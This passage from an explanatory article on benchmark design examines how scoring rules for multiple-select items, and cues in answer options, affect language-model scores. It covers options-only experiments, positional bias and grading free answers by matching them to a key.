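All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key, because a respondent who disagrees with the key on one statement gets no credit for the whole question. SecureBio found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Partial credit would reduce the effect of key errors, but it would also raise the score expected from guessing. Keeping that score low is valuable in a test meant to warn of dangerous knowledge, because a score well above 6 percent is then hard to get by luck.

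### What a consistency penalty could catch

None of these tests deducts points when a model's selections contradict each other. Such a deduction would be redundant under exact-match scoring, because an answer with contradictory selections already scores zero.

A consistency penalty could matter under partial credit, but it would have affected few answers on the medical exam. An answer that contradicts itself must include a distractor, and only about 7.6 percent of the models' answers to the multiple-select items did. The penalty would have applied to at most that share, and to less if some of those answers contained no contradiction.

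A model can also contradict itself by leaving an option unmarked. In the actuarial example, three correct options put an airline's ratio of net debt to value at about 96, 86 and 64 percent in successive years, and a fourth states that its leverage decreased. The fourth follows from the other three, so a model that marks the three figures but not the fourth is inconsistent. A penalty that compares only marked options would not apply here. The model would keep half a point under the half-credit rule, and would get five sixths of a point under plus/minus scoring if the rest of its answer was correct. To penalize the omission as a contradiction, the question writer would have to list which options follow from others, as well as which ones conflict.

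## When do cues in the answer options defeat the scoring?

All the corrections described so far assume that a respondent who doesn't know the answer picks at random. If the wording of the options hints at which ones are correct, a respondent can score above chance without reading the question.

Take the earlier item with the key {A, C} and a respondent who sees only its four options. This respondent judges from the wording whether each option is correct, and is right with probability 0.7 each time, independently of the other judgements. The chance of an exact match is:

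0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

Under plus/minus scoring, the respondent can also earn half a point, either by marking both correct options and one distractor or by marking one correct option and nothing else. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.206, so the average is:

0.240 + 0.5 × (0.206 + 0.206) = 0.446

Under the ladder, the respondent gets all four judgements right with probability 0.240, three with 0.412, two with 0.265 and one with 0.076:

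0.240 × 1 + 0.412 × 0.50 + 0.265 × 0.25 + 0.076 × 0.10 = 0.520

The table compares these averages with the score of the best blind strategy under each rule. The last column applies the chance formula with that score as the floor. It should be zero in every row, because the respondent hasn't read the question.

| Rule | Average from the options alone | Best blind strategy | Share "known", after correction |
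|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.24 | 0.17 | 9% |
| Gaokao-style | 0.34 | 0.25 | 12% |
| Jaccard index | 0.57 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Plus/minus, minimum of zero | 0.45 | 0.25 | 26% |
| Ladder | 0.52 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Share judged correctly | 0.70 | 0.50 | 40% |

On a single-answer item with four options, the same respondent would choose at random among the options that look correct and be right 47 percent of the time. From this, the chance formula estimates that the respondent knows 29 percent of the answers. Switching to multiple-select items with exact match lowers that estimate to 9 percent, or to 19 percent if the blind guesser doesn't know that two options are correct. Plus/minus scoring and the ladder barely lower it, so partial credit removes most of the protection that the multiple-select format offered against this kind of cue.

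### Cues that link the options

Exact match does well in the table only because the four judgements are independent. Suppose instead that the item's author wrote both correct options in careful textbook prose and both distractors more casually. A respondent who notices the two styles only has to decide which one marks the correct options. If they choose the right style 70 percent of the time, all four judgements are right 70 percent of the time and all four are wrong otherwise. The average share judged correctly is still 0.70, but the exact-match score rises from 0.24 to 0.70, and the score under every other rule in the table also rises to 0.70.

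If the respondent instead makes exactly one mistake on 80 percent of items and two on the rest, the share of options judged correctly is again 0.70, but exact match is zero.

A consistency penalty can make linked cues worse. It needs options that can contradict each other, and those contradictions reveal which combinations are impossible. Take these four options, with the question hidden:

> (A) The reaction releases heat (B) The reaction absorbs heat (C) Its surroundings get warmer (D) Its surroundings get cooler

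Only two answers are coherent, {A, C} and {B, D}. A respondent who picks one of them at random gets full marks half the time and never incurs the penalty. If the options weren't linked, a guesser who knew only that two were correct would get full marks one time in six. This respondent uses the same strategy as the coherent guesser on the coupled items, but has fewer coherent answers to choose from.

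Relations between options have already undermined the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark. Each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, and many of the wrong ones were paraphrases of each other. Since only one option could be right, a respondent could rule out any two that meant the same. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a simple decision tree using such relations could reach 79.6 percent accuracy with the question hidden. A working version, which asked a language model to compare the options, got about two thirds right.

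TruthfulQA's developers responded with a version that has only two options per question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) argues that models hadn't exploited the paraphrases much, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version than on the old. The higher scores are weak evidence, since a blind guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or six.

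Unlike a single-answer item, a multiple-select item can have two correct options that paraphrase each other. But paraphrases must be right or wrong together, so if four options consist of two paraphrased pairs, a respondent has only two judgements to make.

### How much a model can get from the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the answer options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). They used each benchmark's training set where one existed. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

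| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on the options alone | Share "known", by the chance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The trained model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's longer lists of options make blind guessing less successful. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models are easier to tell from the correct answer. On a version of MMLU that another tool generated entirely with a language model, the trained model scored 61 percent.

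These figures show that the options contain usable cues, but not that models use them when they take the test. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B still got 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice chance.

Newer models don't need such training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published to test candidates for its appeal courts. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't how the law is worded. A respondent who knows legal language can rule out that distractor without seeing the question.

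Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3 percent right when it saw only the options. It saw each question's options eight times in random orders and was right all eight times on 1,419 questions. Random guessing would do that on about 0.2 questions. Recognizing quotations alone doesn't explain the model's score, since a program that searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the options' wording got only 12.8 percent.

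Ovcharov then discarded every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the remaining 8,128, which is below chance, as expected with the questions it did best on removed. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5 percent of them right with the question text hidden. Filtering out the questions that current models can guess can therefore leave others that later models can guess.

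### Position, labels and worked examples

A model that favors one answer letter can score above chance, which can look like a response to cues in the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent on the filtered Ukrainian questions, where chance is 25 percent, but it answered A on 92 percent of them, and A was correct more often than any other letter.

To separate the effect of answering habits from that of the options' content, Ovcharov moved the correct option to each of the four positions in turn and averaged the four scores. A model that chooses without regard to content then averages exactly 25 percent, so any score above that comes from the content.

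By this measure, GPT-5.6 gained 26.5 points from the options, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 models gained at most 3.1 points. Cues in the options therefore help some of the strongest models most, unlike lucky guesses, which inflate weak models' scores most.

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) introduces NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions in which the question and its four options are all random words. One option is arbitrarily labeled correct, so a respondent should score 25 percent by guessing. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the researchers moved the correct answer to a chosen position in both the examples and the test question. Some of the 13 open models tested had a median accuracy above 95 percent, and none averaged less than 40 percent.

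The researchers planted the pattern that produced this result. If the answer to all five examples is C, answering C again is a sensible guess, and some models' responses gave this reason. The result shows how quickly models pick up such a pattern, but not that ordinary benchmarks contain one. Worked examples on a multiple-select test could similarly reveal how many options are usually correct.

As a remedy, Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with identical dashes and had the model write out its chosen answer. A program then matched that answer to the most similar option. Each model's median accuracy on the nonsense questions fell by 12.5 to 52 points, and several models came close to chance. On five real benchmarks, the remedy cut the variance in accuracy between option orders to about a third of its original level on average, though it made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro.

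On most of the real benchmarks, the models' answers agreed with each other more under the ordinary letters than under the dashes, because the pattern in the examples kept pointing to the same option. A score for consistency alone would have rewarded this bias. The remedy doesn't change the text of the options, so it can't remove cues in their wording.

### The same questions with and without options

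A respondent who has the question can combine it with the options, for instance by substituting each one into an equation to see which fits. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from this. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, both with and without options, and used only questions whose free answers a program could grade. If a model gets a share f right without options and a share a with n options, its gain beyond blind guessing is:

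E = a − (f + (1 − f)/n)

The part in parentheses is the formula for observed accuracy given at the start, with accuracy on questions without options as the measure of what a model knows. OpenAI's o3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly without options, so the formula predicts 83 percent on four-option questions. Nearly all the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored above 90 percent with options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically gained 30 to 40 points when they saw the options before reasoning.

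The options alone can explain only part of this. Qwen3-32B, the model that used them best, scored 13 points above chance with the question hidden. Models also sometimes worked out a slightly wrong answer and then picked the nearest option, but this accounted for only about 23 percent of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

Some of the gain may reflect partial knowledge, if models used it to eliminate wrong answers or check proposed ones. Strict grading of free answers also widened the gap, because the program marked a number wrong if the model gave incorrect extra digits.

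Models' multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how well they answered without options when they reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose immediately. This is hard to enforce with most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again when the options appear.

Raman and colleagues also tried replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct. On four-option questions, this statement was true a quarter of the time. With the question hidden, the change reduced the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. Part of the reduction came from a new bias toward the added option, which the reasoning models chose 56 percent of the time, apparently treating the question as a trick.

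The summary of the 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made. That is a problem for coupled items, which use the marked options as evidence of how a respondent reasoned.

### When success without the question is legitimate

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using knowledge that the item is meant to test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All 12 models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations on ARC to see how the models had chosen their answers.

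Some of the models' explanations relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the question. One model used knowledge of biology to reject options about food chains, because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83 percent of the time on ARC and 77 percent on MMLU, compared with 9 and 13 percent when it answered incorrectly.

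In another case, the correct answer was the odd one out, a cue that the question's author should remove. The question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and its options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and was wrong.

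A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations as soft evidence. One of their checks showed that another model could predict the chosen answer from the explanation. Some models may have seen the questions in training, though when models guessed the question, their wording never exactly matched the original.

Accuracy without the question can overstate how many benchmark items have shortcuts, because models sometimes reconstruct the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 12 benchmarks, counts an item as having a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, find the answer from the options without reconstructing the question. On TruthfulQA, the models got 83 percent right without the question, but only 6 percent of the items had a shortcut. Removing the items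 with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

The share of TruthfulQA items that are flawed could be higher than 6 percent, since a model can guess the question and still choose its answer from a cue, but it is clearly lower than 83 percent.

### Repairs that add new flaws

The audit also compared benchmarks with their repaired versions. MMLU-Pro's extra distractors made the test harder, as its developers intended, but the estimated share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7 to 17 percent, and the share with a distractor that was actually correct rose from 10 to 22 percent. In one item, the keyed answer is that an element's atomic number changes by "zero", and a distractor says that it "does not change", so a model that picks the distractor loses the point for a correct answer. Exact-match scoring of multiple-select items would magnify such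 errors, as it does in the virology test.

Asking a language model to fix the items doesn't work well either. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA questions with a list of each question's writing errors. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. These counts come from language-model judges that agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

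Rewriting distractors can also overcorrect. When Ovcharov rewrote the distractors of the Ukrainian questions, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected by chance. A respondent can then gain by avoiding the option that looks best, because picking one of the other three at random would be right almost 28 percent of the time.

Deleting items does less harm to the ones that remain. *judging by the cover* describes a version of TruthfulQA cut from 790 two-option questions to 476. The pruning removes questions until a program that looks only at surface features of the answers does little better than chance. The smaller set largely preserves the ranking of 14 open models. But a stronger model may respond to cues that such a program misses, as GPT-5.6 did on the questions that had passed Haiku's filter.

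### Testing a multiple-select benchmark with the question hidden

None of the options-only experiments described above used multiple-select items, but some of their findings probably carry over. If a model can tell correct answers from distractors written by another model, it can do so for each option separately, however many are correct. The odd-one-out cue is less likely to carry over, because with two or three correct options there may be no single outlier.

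Ovcharov found no cues in LEXam, a benchmark of law exam questions, but a multiple-select version could have them. Models given only the options scored at chance. Those options are short references such as "i and iii" to statements printed in the question, so hiding the question also hid the statements. A multiple-select version would print the statements as options, exposing any cues in their wording.

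Developers can check a benchmark for cues by running the model on the same items without the questions, keeping the instructions and scoring rule unchanged. They should show the options in several orders, because with only one order they can't tell whether the model chose an option for its position or its content. They should repeat the check with each new generation of models.

If o is the average score with the question hidden and s is the ordinary score, the chance formula becomes:

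k = (s − o)/(1 − o)

Suppose a model scores 0.80 under plus/minus scoring on items like the one with the key {A, C}. Using the best blind score of 0.25 as the floor gives k = 0.73. If the model scores 0.45 from the options alone, using that score as the floor instead lowers k to 0.64. This correction is rough because it assumes that the cues work equally well on the questions the model doesn't know, and that the model uses them as much when it can read the question.

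The same run shows whether cues link the model's judgements of the options. If the model judges 70 percent of options correctly and the judgements are independent, its exact-match score on four-option items should be about 0.24. A much higher score means the judgements tend to be right or wrong together. Scoring the run with and without the consistency penalty would also show whether the penalty lowers the score of a model that relies on cues.

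Hiding the question to test for cues fails on items whose options are complete statements. If the question is "Which of these statements about sodium are true?", hiding it removes almost no information, and a model that knows chemistry will score well without using any cues. The test is informative only if the answers depend on details in the question, such as a patient's symptoms or a table of data.

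An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can build the comparison into the score. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, propose scoring each option by how far the question shifts its probability, so an option gains nothing from being attractive on its own. In their experiments, this score stayed stable when they modified the options, while scores based on the probabilities alone were sensitive to the options' superficial features.

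### Removing the options

The most direct way to remove option cues is to ask the question without options. That used to require human graders or questions with very short answers. Chandak and colleagues have the model answer freely, then give a second model the question, the response and the correct answer. The second model decides only whether the response matches the correct answer.

They tested this on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, where a program can reliably check whether a free-form answer is right. The table shows how closely each method's results for Qwen2.5-7B matched the program's on each question. The measure, Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

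| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately, all of which must be right | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grades free answers without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters matches free answers to the correct one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matches free answers to the correct one | 0.98 |

The method in the second row is close to a multiple-select item scored by exact match. It put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50 percent, and matching put it at about 52 percent, but the two methods often gave different results for which questions the model could answer. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that two formats measure the same thing. This also applies to the coupled physics test, whose average matched that of the written version.

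The comparison somewhat favors matching, because the matching model and the checking program graded the same free responses, while the multiple-choice methods gave the model a different task. The agreement of 0.97 shows that the automatic grader is accurate. Success on the multiple-choice task is a poor predictor of success on the free-response task, as the values of 0.26 and 0.43 show.

Human graders checked the method on 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond, all with answers in words. Recent models matched answers about as reliably as the graders agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close.

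Across 17 models, matching also cost no more in total than multiple choice when DeepSeek V3 was the grader, and a cheaper grader lowered the cost. Models write longer responses when they have options, because they often solve the problem first and then go through the list if their answer isn't on it. Grading adds little cost compared with these longer responses.

Models score considerably lower without answer options. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from four benchmarks to remove the options, then graded most answers by fixed rules and the rest with a language model. GPT-5's score fell from 79.2 to 59.5 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and from 84.6 to 67.6 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some smaller open models lost more than 25 points on MMMU.

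Blind guessing accounts for only about three points of the 17-point drop on MMLU-Pro, because a model that knows 67.6 percent of the answers and guesses among ten options on the rest would score 70.8. The other 14 points include help from cues, but also legitimate recognition of right answers and elimination of wrong ones.

Training on multiple-choice questions can widen the gap between a model's scores with and without answer options. After such training, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 51.6 to 56.4 percent on MMMU with options, but fell from 21.4 to 17.1 percent without them, on the questions that still made sense in that form.

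Many questions don't make sense without their options. Liu and colleagues estimate that only 48.9 percent of MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1 percent of MMMU questions can be asked without them. "Which of the following statements is true?" needs its options, and so does a question that has many reasonable answers, only one of which is listed. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of their questions for the same reason, and the ones they kept were more often from science and mathematics.

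Questions with several correct answers are even harder to ask without options. "Which numbers between 20 and 30 are prime?" works well because the full answer is a short list. But if a question asks for reasons to stop a drug, the grader needs a list of every acceptable reason, and the benchmark still needs a rule for incomplete or partly wrong answers. A model that lists every plausible answer is doing much the same as one that marks every option. Chandak and colleagues restricted their human comparison to questions with a single correct answer and didn't test whether the matching model would wrongly accept vague or multiple answers.

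For questions that depend on their options, Liu and colleagues turn each option into a statement and ask the model to judge all of them true or false. They do this for about 20 percent of the rewritten MMLU-Pro questions and half of those in EMMA, a benchmark of science problems with images. The model therefore still sees the options and any cues in their wording. If it must judge every statement correctly to earn credit, some of the measured drop in scores comes from this exact-match rule rather than from the loss of cues.
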